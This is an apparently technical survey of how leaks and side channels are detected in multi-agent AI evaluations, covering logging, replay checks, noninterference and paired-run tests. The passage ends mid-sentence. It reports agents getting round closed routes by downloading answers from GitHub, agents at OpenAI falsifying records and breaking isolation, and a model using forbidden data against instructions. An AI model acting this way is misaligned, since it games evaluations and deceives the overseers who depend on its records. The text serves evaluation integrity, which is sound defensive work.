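Zarov and colleagues found many of these routes open when they audited the 147 environments in which they trained Avalon-M1. In 60 of them, the environment returned the reference answer to the model, or partial material such as a marking scheme or the names of hidden tests. This rate does not predict how often a harness exposes one agent's secrets to another, because these were training environments, not multi-agent evaluations, and they had to hide the answer from the whole team. But the faults are ordinary programming mistakes that anyone building a multi-agent harness could make.

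Most of these leaks came through feedback text, tool results that the software converted to text without removing the metadata, and error messages shown to the agent so that it could try again. In SWE-rebench V2, a collection of programming tasks with hidden tests, every failed submission returned the name and result of every hidden test. After the repair, the environment reported only whether the submission was correct, its score and some counts.

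In 14 environments, agents could recover a solution from their surroundings or exploit a grader that relied on files they could change. Several environments kept the hidden tests in a folder that the agents could find. The researchers changed these environments to copy the tests into a randomly named folder when an agent submits its work, and to delete them after grading. Other solutions remained in version control, which stores a program's successive versions. In 519 of 2,698 tasks from one collection, the code that the agents were supposed to write was still on the project's main branch. Zarov and colleagues fixed this by rebuilding each project's history so that agents could reach nothing later than the task's starting point.

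Agents sometimes used another route when one was closed. In one audit, after the researchers had cleaned the histories, agents in 24 of 66 sessions on a set of programming tasks downloaded the project or the relevant change from GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The agents chose whether to download anything, so this was not a controlled experiment, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the downloads.

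Zarov and colleagues wrote rules for each task that allow or deny particular sites, addresses and types of request, because cutting off the network entirely would have broken tasks that need to download software during setup. The rules have to be this specific because an approved service may also offer the answer. For instance, the public download service for the Go programming language supplies later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair. The environment can use a looser policy during setup, but it switches to the strict one before the agent's first command and closes every connection left over from setup.

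Agents had administrator rights inside their sandbox, the closed-off computer where they worked, and could change almost any file there, including the programs an evaluator might use to look for tampering. The researchers therefore kept reference answers on a server outside the sandbox, and they also enforced the network rules and recorded every tool call from outside it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an incident at OpenAI, illustrates the risk. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and agents had falsified parts of some records.

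Zarov and colleagues first noticed many of the faults in records of what agents had done, rather than by reading the environments' code. They conclude that "every model-visible channel is a leak channel". They include the model's memory of its training data, which no sandbox can block and which may have helped the model in a betting task.

### What agents disclose to each other

An agent's final answer does not reliably show what information it has received or passed on. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent the user a harmless appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a "vault" of private facts, typically 29, of which the task requires about three. Passing on any of the others counts as a violation.

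The benchmark covers seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, inputs to tools, outputs from tools, shared memory, system logs and saved files. El Yagoubi and colleagues collected 4,979 traces from five models. Each trace records two runs of the same scenario, one by a single agent and one by a coordinator and a worker. The full-scale results cover three of the channels.

| Where the violation occurred | Share of traces |
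|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| At least one of the three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

In 2,076 of the traces (41.7%), the two agents' final output was clean but their messages or memory contained a violation. The paper's abstract describes this as 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem, because an audit of final outputs alone would have missed about 60% of the traces that contained a violation. An audit of outputs and messages would have missed none of them, because every trace with a violation in memory also had one in a message or an output.

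The 68.8% figure is not a general rate. It comes from pairs of agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and the rate for messages ranged from 28.1% for Claude to 96.2% for Mistral Large. A smaller test of four agent frameworks found rates between 28% and 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in their main data, but attacks can't explain it, because messages contained violations in 69.3% of the main traces without any attack. Messages contained violations more often than final outputs for all five models, but in a smaller set of scenarios chosen to test defences, final outputs had violations 48% of the time and the internal channels 31%. The results evidently depend heavily on the scenarios and the set-up.

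El Yagoubi and colleagues call all of this "leakage", but state that they mainly measure breaches of a policy against unnecessary sharing. Usually no outsider received the data, and the software delivered it as designed. These are therefore disclosures by agents rather than leaks, so the numbers don't measure how often a harness breaks its own visibility rules.

The advice about where to look still applies. An evaluator who keeps only final answers can't reconstruct how an agent learned something, so the record has to include messages, memory and tool inputs. In samples of 100 scenarios per model, agents passed private data to tools in 62% to 86% of cases. System logs contained private data even more often, so a log that agents can read becomes a side channel itself.

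Searching the record for the exact words of a secret misses disclosures that reword it. Of 226 disclosures that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified by how they had detected them, 184 were paraphrases or other rewordings, such as saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. On a labelled test set, a search for planted marker strings found only 8% of the disclosures. Adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93%. Even a good judge may miss a fact that two agents have agreed to express in an innocent-looking way.

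Evaluators could also filter the messages. In 120 scenarios, a prototype that removed unnecessary private data from messages and memory reduced violations in those channels from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the task success rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a hospital, but in an evaluation of teamwork, filtering would change the channel and therefore what the evaluator set out to measure.

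### When disclosure is the result

In a test of secret-keeping, the evaluator wants to measure disclosures. He and colleagues counted them in two of the SocialGym games. In Chameleon, the strongest models at least kept the secret word out of their clues, but five of the ten models sometimes gave the word itself as a clue. Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game, including one in which the secret word was "sleet" and all four of its informed players gave "sleet" as a clue.

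Similarly, in Spyfall, everyone except the Spy knows a location, and the Spy tries to work it out. Six of the ten models named the location outright in 19% to 82% of the games in which they were supposed to conceal it. As in Chameleon, the discussion was public, so these were disclosures rather than leaks.

An evaluator can tell a disclosure from a leak by finding where the secret first appears in the Spy's observations. If it first appears in another player's public speech, that player disclosed it, but if it first appears in the Spy's opening prompt or in a message from the environment, the software leaked it. The order of events can also change who is responsible. In 15 of the 91 Spyfall games that He and colleagues counted as disclosures, the Spy had named the location first and another player had only repeated it. Excluding these games lowered the range for the six models to between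 11% and 78%.

The secret-keeping scores also appear to measure an ability. Across the ten models, they correlated at 0.85 in Chameleon and 0.91 in Spyfall with scores on FANToM, which tests whether a model can keep track of who knows what in a conversation. Their correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were lower, between 0.34 and 0.51. Ten models is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if keeping a secret depends on remembering who is listening.

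He and colleagues also closed a channel altogether by replaying 270 games of Werewolf without the discussion phase, using the same models, seats and roles. The seer, who still learned players' allegiances at night, voted for a werewolf 60% of the time. The other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give (41%), and the werewolves won 73% of the games, up from 56%. Removing the discussion had also removed a chance to reason in writing before the vote, so the researchers replaced it with a private reasoning turn. The werewolves still won 69% of the games, which suggests that the villagers did worse mainly because they lacked each other's information.

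Closing the permitted channel is an easy way to test for side channels. If the villagers had still voted as well as before, an evaluator would have had good reason to look for another route from the seer to the rest of the village. The test works best when the channel is the only legitimate source of the information. In Resistance, a game about finding hidden saboteurs, the saboteurs' share of wins rose only from 59% to 70% without discussion, but the other players could still learn from public team proposals, votes and mission results.

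## Observation logs and how to check them

A multi-agent run can leave four records, and developers tend to call any of them "the log". The environment's event log lists what actually happened, including events some agents could not see. An observation log lists exactly what one agent received and when. A decision trace records how the agent responded, including its written reasoning, its tool calls and the action the software extracted from its reply. The final output is the result the evaluator scores.

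Suppose door 3 is correct in the four-door game and A sends a 1, meaning "door 3 or 4". A bug in the harness then adds the environment's internal record to B's prompt, and B opens door 3.

| Record | What it contains | Does it reveal the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Door 3 is correct, A sent 1, B opened door 3 | No, all of these events are legal |
| Decision trace | B's reasoning and its choice of door 3 | Only if B happens to mention the extra line |
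| Final output | Door 3, reward 1 | No, B can win half the time without a leak |
| B's observation log | The instructions, the bit, and a line giving the correct door | Yes |

The event log is accurate here but doesn't show the leak, because the fault occurred later, when the harness built the prompt. The decision trace might happen to show it, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influenced its answer, so an evaluator who finds no sign of the leak there can't conclude that B never saw the number. Only the observation log directly shows whether B received the number, though it doesn't show whether B used it.

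### What an entry should contain

An entry should let someone who wasn't present work out what the agent received, where it came from and why the harness delivered it. Here is a sufficient entry for the moment when B receives A's bit:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | doors-0417 |
| Agent | B |
| Step | 2 |
| Time | 10:15:02.118 UTC, 1 December 2026 |
| Exact text delivered | "Message from A: 1" |
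| Source | Message channel, A's action at step 1 |
| Visibility rule | Rule 2: B receives A's bit once, before choosing |
| Software | Environment 1.3, harness 2.0, model version as returned by the provider |
| Random seed | 7291 |

The log has to record the exact text because a summary such as "delivered A's message" would look the same with or without a leak. The harness should also store the complete request it sends to the model. If the logged pieces, joined in order, don't reproduce that request byte for byte, something entered the prompt without its own log entry, and a prompt template is a likely source.

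The harness must record a rule for every piece of text it delivers, so the evaluator can immediately investigate any piece that has none. But a rule number proves little by itself, because the software that wrongly delivered a secret may also have attached a legitimate-looking rule to it.

The seed and version numbers let an evaluator rebuild the environment's side of the run, but not the model's. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents that build statistical models to predict deaths in hospital, and found that the commercial models it used did not give reproducible answers even when the task's seed was fixed. An evaluator therefore needs the record of such a run to audit it. The model's name can also mislead. In August 2026 a request for "deepseek-chat" went to DeepSeek V3, and in September the same name returned V4.1-Flash. The researchers knew this because they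 logged both the requested name and the returned one.

### Replaying a run

With an event log and an observation log for each agent, an evaluator can check a whole run mechanically:

1. Start the recorded version of the environment with the recorded seed.
2. Feed in the agents' recorded actions in order, without calling the models again. If the resulting events differ from the event log, stop and find out why.
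3. At each step $t$, apply the visibility rules to the events so far, and list the items $E_i^t$ that agent $i$ was entitled to receive.
4. Read the items $D_i^t$ that the harness delivered from the agent's observation log.
5. Flag every item that is in one list but not the other, and every item that arrived at the wrong step or in the wrong order.

In symbols, the two kinds of mismatch are

$$\text{extra}_i^t = D_i^t \setminus E_i^t, \qquad \text{missing}_i^t = E_i^t \setminus D_i^t$$

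where $X \setminus Y$ means the items in $X$ that are not in $Y$. In the example, B was entitled to the bit and received the bit plus the line with the correct door, so the check flags that line as extra.

An extra item is a leak if it carries information about the hidden state. An extra line break usually doesn't, so a check on exact text will raise some false alarms until the evaluator adjusts it. A missing item also distorts the score, though it isn't a leak. If A's bit never arrives, B's best chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and an evaluator might conclude that the two agents coordinate badly.

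The code in step 3 must be separate from the context builder that produced the prompts. Otherwise a bug in the context builder will appear on both sides of the comparison, and the check will miss it. Ideally, someone who has not read the context builder writes the check from the visibility rules alone.

The check should also run on the raw log entries. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that trace viewers may condense a chain of tool calls into a single line such as "Analyze data", and that when the chain crosses several agents, there may be no single view that shows all of it.

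Replay has two limits even when the code is right. The first is that it can't judge the content of free text. If the rules let B see whatever A writes, the check can confirm that the message reached the right agent at the right time, but it will accept any content. The four-door game avoids this because its rule also fixes the form of the message, so the check can reject anything other than a 0 or a 1. In a game with conversation, the evaluator has to search the messages separately for disclosures.

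The check can also miss text that depends on the hidden state without naming it, such as a player list that puts the werewolves first. The check accepts any order unless the rules specify one.

### What existing systems record

*MINDGAMES* (2026) comes close to a true observation log. It describes a competition in which 944 agents from 76 teams played four text games, with a record of each player's side of every game. For player $i$, the environment stores the trajectory

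$$\tau_i = \big((o_{i,1}, a_{i,1}), \dots, (o_{i,T_i}, a_{i,T_i})\big)$$

where $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the action that followed it, and $T_i$ is the number of turns on which the player acted. One of the games is Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf. An evaluator could take every villager's trajectory from it and look for night messages that only the mafia should have received.

Players who never act, such as a villager who dies on the first night, have no trajectory. The 29,571 games had 104,518 seats, but the dataset contains 94,132 trajectories, so about one seat in ten has no record. In Codenames, a word game in which an illegal clue ends play at once, the share is 27%. These players could not have exploited a leak, but the observations they received might have revealed one. An evaluator who wants to test the environment as well as the players should log everything sent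 to every seat, including anything that arrives after a player's last action.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, record tool calls and messages instead of whole observations. They wrote 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, most of which need a small team of agents with different permissions. Each tool call record contains the arguments and the result, and each message record contains the sender, the receiver and the content. Every record also has a time, a run identifier and a position in one overall sequence. A message to the whole team becomes a separate record for each recipient, so an evaluator can list everything a given agent's teammates sent to it.

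After the run, a program searches the trace for four kinds of violation: using a tool that the role should not use, applying a permitted tool to the wrong record, writing to a forbidden recipient, and passing on sensitive content. The matching is deterministic, so anyone with the trace can repeat the audit without running the agents again. In one comparison, teams followed the rules about who may contact whom better than the rules about what they may share, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on the first and 0.58 on the second.

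Those are disclosures by agents. The trace is less useful for finding leaks by the harness, because it records tool calls and messages but not the role prompt or accumulated context that the harness gave each model. If the harness had pasted one role's instructions into another role's prompt, the checker would have no record of it.

Liu and colleagues also keep the audit rules and completion checks out of the agents' reach. The software derives both from the task file, but loads them and does any scoring only after the run has ended. An agent therefore can't word its messages to get past the detector or learn from a running score which actions count against it.

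The drawback is that an agent may break a rule it was never told about. The average task contains about 28 entries that forbid a role from using a tool and about 19 that mark a tool as unnecessary. Calling an unnecessary tool counts as a minor violation. Withholding the rules does no harm in an audit for leaks, because the visibility rules apply to the environment, not the agents. In a test of secret-keeping, it would be fairer to tell the agents what to keep secret and withhold only the method of detection.

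Gao and colleagues keep an event log and decision traces for their Werewolf game. The event log contains public events, such as speeches and votes, and private ones, such as the seer's results. Each decision trace records the player, role, phase, prompt version, extracted action, number of retries and whether the software had to substitute a safe action. It includes only a summary of the input. To recover the exact prompt, an evaluator would have to rerun the same version of the context builder on the event log and trust that no later code had added anything to it.

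Gao and colleagues report that no role information got past the clean-up layer in any of 11,724 decisions. That is reassuring about the text players produce, but it isn't evidence about the text they receive. For that, the researchers rely on the isolation built into their code and on automated tests of it.

### What the logs of 1,080 games could explain

Gao and colleagues used these records to study 1,080 games, all played by the model DeepSeek-Chat. In the main comparison, they ran a game on each of 200 seeds twice, once with software estimates of how likely each player was to hold each role in the players' prompts, and once without. The good side, which is everyone except the werewolves, won 41 games (20.5%) without the estimates and 78 (39.0%) with them. It won only with the estimates on 58 seeds and only without them on 21, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

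A leak could have caused a jump like this if the software had computed the estimates from the true roles, but the recorded estimates make that unlikely. In 150 further games, where only the good side received the estimates, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time. A random pick among the eight other players would be right about 37.5% of the time, and estimates based on the true roles would almost always be right.

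The logs did not settle what caused the rise. The players' choices matched the top suspect only about 21% of the time, so they were not simply following the estimates. It also mattered who had them, but in an unexpected way:

| Who received the estimates | Games | Good side's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 |
| The good side only | 150 | 0.253 |
| The werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 |
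| Everyone | 200 | 0.390 |

If the estimates worked by helping their readers find werewolves, giving them only to the good side should have helped that side most. The baseline prompts also omitted the estimates but kept the structure designed around them, which may have made the baseline players worse. Gao and colleagues therefore report an association without claiming to know the mechanism.

The records show one change in behaviour, in the witch's use of poison. She can poison one player, and a mistake kills someone on her own side. She used the poison in 29 games without the estimates and was wrong in 22 of them, compared with 11 games and 4 mistakes with the estimates. Fewer mistakes can't fully explain the 37 additional wins, because even if all 22 mistakes had made the good side lose, avoiding them would have added at most 22 wins.

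The records also helped the researchers reject a plausible improvement, a more forceful instruction to follow the estimates. In 80 games with that instruction, agreement with the top suspect rose only from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%. That drop is well within the sampling error, but there was no sign of a benefit.

More detailed logs would probably not have identified the mechanism, since a log records only what the players received and did in the games that took place. Different games are needed. Gao and colleagues suggest one version with the estimates shuffled and another whose prompt never had a section for them.

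### Failures that look like results

When a model's provider is overloaded, some requests fail, and the harness has to substitute something for the missing reply. In Werewolf, these failures hurt the good side more. If the witch's decision fails, her turn is skipped and the good side loses the use of her power, but if one werewolf's choice of victim fails, the other werewolves can still choose. Heavy load could therefore raise the werewolves' win rate without any change in how well the models play.

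Gao and colleagues log the error rate, the retries, the substituted actions and the limit on simultaneous requests for every set of games. They analyse a set separately if its rate of errors or substitutions differs substantially from the others. To see whether load had affected the main result, they ran 100 more games of the version with estimates for everyone, raising the limit on simultaneous requests from 4 to 32. No model call failed in either set, so neither had to be analysed separately.

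The good side won 30% of the high-load games, compared with 39% before. The margin of error on the smaller set is about nine points, so the difference may well be due to chance. The comparison rules out failed calls as the reason for the main result, but it doesn't show how much damage such failures would do.

A substituted action can also look like cheating. In the tests by Bao and colleagues, an agent was supposed to build its model only from facts known when a patient was admitted, not later ones such as length of stay. If the software could not read the agent's decision, it fell back on using all the available data, including the forbidden items. In one early batch, agents with an explicit instruction made eight readable decisions, none of which broke the rule, and two unreadable ones. Counting the fallbacks as the agents' choices would have changed the result from 0 violations out of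 8 to 2 out of 10.

Half of the 882 Secret Mafia games in the final stage contained at least one error. The top-ranked agent in the division for small models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but another player made an error in 129 of them, and 61 ended because of an opponent's fatal error. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking largely reflected who survived other players' mistakes. The organisers could work this out only because they had recorded every invalid action and who made it.

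An observation log should record each failed delivery and its cause. The replay will flag the message as missing, but the evaluator also needs to know whether the cause was a timeout, a fault in the filter or an agent that had already left the game.

### Who writes the log

An agent should have no part in writing its own observation log. The safest place for the logger is outside the agents' sandbox, at the last point before a request goes to the model. If it records the prompt any earlier, later code can add text that the log misses. Bao and colleagues capture the outgoing request at this point, byte for byte.

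This still misses an agent that writes a script to copy the answer from a forbidden file straight into its submission without printing it, because nothing from the file would appear in a request to the model. If agents can run code, the evaluator needs separate records of file access and network traffic, again made outside the sandbox.

Liu and colleagues collect traces in two ways. For some agent frameworks, the evaluators' code wraps each tool and records each call as it happens. For products such as Claude Code and Codex, a collector reads the product's saved session files after the run. The second method is convenient because it leaves the product unchanged, but it depends on agents being unable to edit those files before they are collected. Tampering is a real risk, since METR found falsified records when it investigated the agents at OpenAI.

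Liu and colleagues also flag any run with no tool calls and no final output, because this usually means session files are missing or the harness failed silently. Without this flag, a checker would find no violations in an empty trace and pass it.

To detect later changes, Bao and colleagues compute a SHA-256 hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Their validation program fails if the list of hashes is missing or a hash doesn't match. It also checks for contradictions inside a record, such as a count of forbidden items that disagrees with the list of items. They tested the program on 11 deliberately corrupted inputs, and it rejected all of them. Such tests are useful because a validator that accepts everything would also pass any test that used only valid files.

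Hashes have limits, and Bao and colleagues state that their checks establish the integrity and consistency of the files without replaying every call. A fingerprint can't show that the logger captured everything in the first place. An intruder who can change both the file and the list of hashes can make them match again, so the list belongs somewhere that neither the agents nor the harness can rewrite. An evaluator can also link the entries by including each one's hash in the next:

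$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. Deleting or changing an entry in the middle alters every later hash. Cutting entries off the end leaves the remaining hashes unchanged, so the evaluator can detect it only if the last hash is also stored elsewhere.

Bao and colleagues also give an example of the problem a missing log causes. In August 2026, DeepSeek V3 used forbidden data in 9 of 10 runs despite an explicit instruction not to. In fully logged runs a month later, neither DeepSeek V4.1-Flash nor GPT-6 Astra did so in any of its 10 runs. The models, the interfaces and parts of the test software had all changed in between. The raw records of the August runs are unavailable, so nobody can check what the agents saw.

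### When the log is the leak

A complete set of logs contains every secret in the game, because the event log includes the true roles or the correct door and the observation logs together include every agent's private information. If the harness saves them in a folder that an agent can list, it creates a worse leak than most of those the logs could detect. The AgentLeak results showed that ordinary system logs often contain private data too. The harness should be able to add entries to the log store, but agents should not be able to read or write to it.

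Log details can also end up in a prompt. The single sequence number in Liu and colleagues' traces helps an evaluator put events in order, but in a Werewolf prompt it would leak information the same way a shared message counter would. Fields such as the seed, the source and the visibility rule should stay in the log entry and out of the text the agent receives.

A byte-exact log may also contain secrets from outside the game. Bao and colleagues capture the body of each request but remove the access key, which is in the header, before writing anything to disk. Their program also will not start if someone pairs real patient data with a model hosted by an outside company. An evaluator who must delete part of the delivered text should mark the place and keep a hash of the original. Otherwise, the replay will report an unexplained mismatch.

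Publishing logs lets other people check a result, but it also gives future agents access to the logs. The *MINDGAMES* organisers released all their trajectories, together with a fixed set of strong agents from the competition for new entrants to play against. Anyone preparing a new agent can study how those opponents played or train on the games. That may be acceptable for an open research resource, but a good score against these opponents could partly reflect familiarity with them. In the four-door game, a published log would reveal the answers to any later run that reused its seeds, so the evaluator should release logs only for seeds that are no longer in use.

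## Comparing runs to find leaks

Suppose B's prompt in the four-door game lists the doors it may open, and a bug in the environment always puts the correct door first. In one run B reads "You may open door 3, 1, 2 or 4", and door 3 is correct. Nothing in B's log breaks a rule, so replaying the run reveals no mismatch. A properly shuffled list would also start with the correct door in a quarter of runs.

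The pattern appears only when the evaluator compares several runs. With a proper shuffle, the correct door would be first on the list in all five runs only about once in a thousand tries. The bug puts it first every time, so an agent that always opens the first door wins every game.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the property that this bug breaks. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. They model a system as a machine in which users issue commands, each command may change the state, and an output function determines what each user sees. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, $\text{out}_u(w)$ what user $u$ sees after it, and $\text{purge}_G(w)$ the same sequence without the commands of group $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if

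$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u\big(\text{purge}_G(w)\big) \quad \text{for every } w$$

The condition is strict. In one of their examples, the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file must not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always tell that user it doesn't exist, even after someone else creates it.

In the four-door game, we can treat the draw of the correct door as a command from a dealer. Deleting the draw would leave a game with no correct door, so an evaluator changes the draw instead. The definition still applies, because two sequences that differ only in the dealer's commands are identical once those commands are deleted. B must therefore see the same thing in both runs. With the bug, B sees a list that starts with 3 in one run and 1 in the other.

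Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why checking runs one at a time cannot establish noninterference. A rule such as "B receives A's bit only once" is a property of single runs, because the record of a run is enough to tell whether that run obeys it. With noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in others. For example, the list "3, 1, 2, 4" is harmless if B would have received the same list with door 1 correct. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of runs a hyperproperty, and argue that information flow is a matter of "correlations between (not within) executions".

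Randomness complicates the comparison. In one of their examples, a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so comparing the possible outputs shows no difference. But if the program picks each of the three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times out of three. An evaluator therefore has to compare how often B sees each observation, or remove the randomness by fixing the seed. Once the environment is deterministic, one pair of runs in which B's logs differ is enough to refute noninterference.

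The condition is also too strict for a whole game, because A's bit is supposed to depend on the door. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives the example of an election, which should keep each vote secret but has to publish a tally that depends on the votes. Each of the following tests has to stop before the permitted bit arrives, hold it constant or allow for what it can convey.

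### The paired-run test

In a paired-run test, the evaluator runs the environment twice, changes only the hidden state, and compares what an agent receives. Language models would add differences of their own, so scripts take the agents' places:

1. Write a script for A that sends a fixed bit whatever the correct door is, and a script for B that takes a fixed series of actions.
2. Fix the random seed, the clock and the run identifier.
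3. Run the game once for each correct door, setting the door directly instead of drawing it.
4. Compare B's observation logs byte for byte, up to the reply that reports whether B has won.
5. Repeat with the other bit, with other seeds, and with scripts that make mistakes, such as opening door 5 or sending an empty reply.

Step 4 catches the door-order bug in the first pair of runs. Step 5 includes clumsy scripts because leaks often come through error messages, which a script that plays perfectly never triggers. With four doors, two bits, ten scripts for B and 20 seeds, the full set is 1,600 runs. None of them calls a model, so the whole test costs almost nothing and can run after every change to the code.

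A difference between the logs isn't always a leak. Suppose a programmer builds the list with the correct door first and then shuffles it properly. With a fixed seed, the shuffle makes the same moves each time, so the correct door might always land in third place, and B's list will change with the door. But over many seeds, every order is equally likely whichever door is correct, so an agent that doesn't know the seed learns nothing about the correct door from the list. Sorting the doors by number before the shuffle removes this false alarm and keeps the order from revealing the correct door if an agent learns the seed.

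A pass covers only the seeds, doors and scripts that the evaluator tried. Security researchers can sometimes prove a result for all inputs using self-composition, a technique that Clarkson and Schneider generalise. It joins a program to a renamed copy of itself, so that comparing two runs becomes checking an ordinary property of one larger program. Such a proof is realistic for the four-door game, but much less so for a harness that includes a web browser and a file system. Scripts also don't explore, while a live agent may list a folder that nobody thought to write a script for.

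Setting the door by hand can hide a leak. Suppose the environment seeds two random generators with 7291, one that draws the correct door and one that shuffles the list. Both generators then produce the same numbers, so in real games the order of the list may reveal the door. In the paired-run test, the evaluator overrides the draw but the shuffle stays the same for all four doors, so the logs match. To find this bug, the evaluator has to look at games in which the environment drew the door.

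### Predicting the hidden state from a log

A second test uses ordinary runs. The evaluator collects a few hundred, keeps only what B received before A's bit arrived, and trains a classifier to predict the correct door from that text. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on runs it wasn't trained on, B's log contains information about the door that it shouldn't. The classifier would soon detect the door-order bug, and with enough runs it could also detect the link between the two generators.

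Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, use a classifier's error to estimate how much a system reveals about its secrets. The target of the estimate is the Bayes risk, which is the error of the best possible guesser:

$$R^* = 1 - \sum_{o} \max_{s}\; P(s)\,P(o \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the secret and $o$ is what the guesser observes. The best guesser names the most probable secret given each observation. In the four-door game, $R^*$ is 3/4 if B's early log is unrelated to the door, and 0 with the door-order bug. No classifier can have a lower true error than $R^*$, so a classifier with an error rate clearly below 3/4 shows that the log depends on the door. For example, a classifier guessing by chance would average 50 correct predictions in 200 fresh runs, and would get 75 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such sets of runs.

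An error of 3/4 proves much less, because another classifier might have found a leak. Cherubin and colleagues stress that no estimator can guarantee accuracy from a limited number of examples. In one of their simulated systems, counting how often each output occurred took 35,016 examples to settle on the right value, while a method that treats nearby outputs as similar needed only 333. In another, designed so that nearness was misleading, counting needed 22,908 examples and the other method needed 29,863. They recommend running several methods and using the one that settles fastest.

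Comparing runs is also a weak way to find rare leaks. If an error text names the correct door in one run out of 50, a perfect classifier would be right in 26.5% of runs instead of 25%, a difference of three runs in 200. Replaying each log against the rules works much better for that leak, because a single occurrence is enough to find it.

A trained classifier can find patterns that a model wouldn't notice if an evaluator only asked it to guess. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, show this with questions about images. They split each benchmark into five parts, trained a language model on the text of four parts without the images, scored it on the fifth, and rotated. On the multiple-choice questions of a benchmark called VSI-Bench, the score rose from 25.5% before training to 39.1% after it. On MMStar, whose designers had already used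 language models to remove questions that needed no image, it rose only from 24.2% to 29.5%. The scores before training were similar, so they didn't reveal this difference between the benchmarks. A third benchmark, CV-Bench, shows the kind of pattern a model can learn, since books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involved them.

Two precautions from Brown and colleagues also apply to agents' logs. Questions about the same scene share details, so a random split lets a classifier recognise a scene instead of finding a general pattern. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same part of the split lowered the VSI-Bench score of a simpler classifier from 43.0% to 38.8%. An evaluator who reuses scenarios should likewise keep all runs of a scenario in the same part. The classifier's inputs must also not accidentally contain the answer. To check this, Brown and colleagues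 suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out part and confirming that none of its input features change.

The test stops when A's bit arrives, because from then on B's log is supposed to depend on the door. To cover the rest of the game, an evaluator can replace A with a script that sends random bits. Then nothing B receives before the result should help predict the door.

### The information ceiling

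The evaluator can also check the score instead of the logs, because a limit on how much information the channel can carry implies a limit on how often B can win. *Belief in Information Flow* describes this kind of security policy, which allows a flow of "at most k bits" per execution instead of banning all flow.

The ceiling of 1/2 for the four doors came earlier from counting B's information states. The general version allows B to use any strategy. Let the hidden state $S$ take $N$ equally likely values, and let the permitted message $M$ carry $b$ bits, so that it has at most $2^b$ values. If B names the state $g(m)$ after receiving message $m$, its chance of being right is

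$$P_{\text{win}} = \sum_m P\big(M=m,\; S=g(m)\big) \;\le\; \sum_m P\big(S=g(m)\big) \;\le\; \frac{2^b}{N}$$

The first inequality holds because two events can't both happen more often than either one happens. The second holds because each term is $1/N$ and there are at most $2^b$ terms. If B tosses coins, or A and B agree on a random code in advance, the result is an average over fixed strategies, so it can't exceed the limit either. With one bit and four doors, the limit is 2/4, or 50%.

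*An All-But-One Entropic Uncertainty Relation, and Application to Password-based Identification* (2011) proves a more general inequality: $b$ extra bits multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most $2^b$, whatever the guesser knew before. It also applies when the doors aren't equally likely. If door 1 is correct 40% of the time and the others 20% each, B can win 40% of its games alone and at most 80% with one extra bit. This limit is correct but higher than B can reach. One bit lets B choose between only two doors, so it can win at most 60%.

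Suppose B wins 70 games out of 100. A pair playing perfectly with a 50% ceiling would do that well about once in 25,000 sets of 100 games, so B almost certainly had more than one bit of information. Before concluding there was a leak, the evaluator should check the assumptions behind the 50% ceiling. If A could stay silent, the ceiling was 75% and there may be no leak. A second try, or doors repeated from games the model has seen before, would also raise the ceiling.

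A smaller excess over the ceiling can occur by chance, without a leak. A pair that plays perfectly wins 60 or more games out of 100 about 3% of the time, so if 20 pairs all play at the ceiling, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them wins 60 or more. It takes about 1,000 games to clearly distinguish a true win rate of 55% from the ceiling.

A score of 45 out of 100 doesn't rule out a leak. Two agents that use their bit fairly well could score 45, but so could a team in which B ignores A, finds the correct door in a shared folder in 27% of games and guesses in the rest. The ceiling is the most that honest agents can achieve, so a leak can raise a bad team's score a long way without exceeding it.

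The test is also useless when the channel is wide. A single turn of the question-answering dialogue in MASBench can carry tens of thousands of bits, so the ceiling there is 100%.

### Conditional independence

The logs can reveal the B that reads a shared folder, even if the folder itself isn't in them. The idea is that an agent can act only on what it has received. Let $L$ be B's complete log up to its choice, and let $U$ be whatever randomness the model uses when it samples its reply. B's action is then some function $g(L, U)$. If $U$ has nothing to do with the log or the door, then for any action $a$, log $\ell$ and door $s$,

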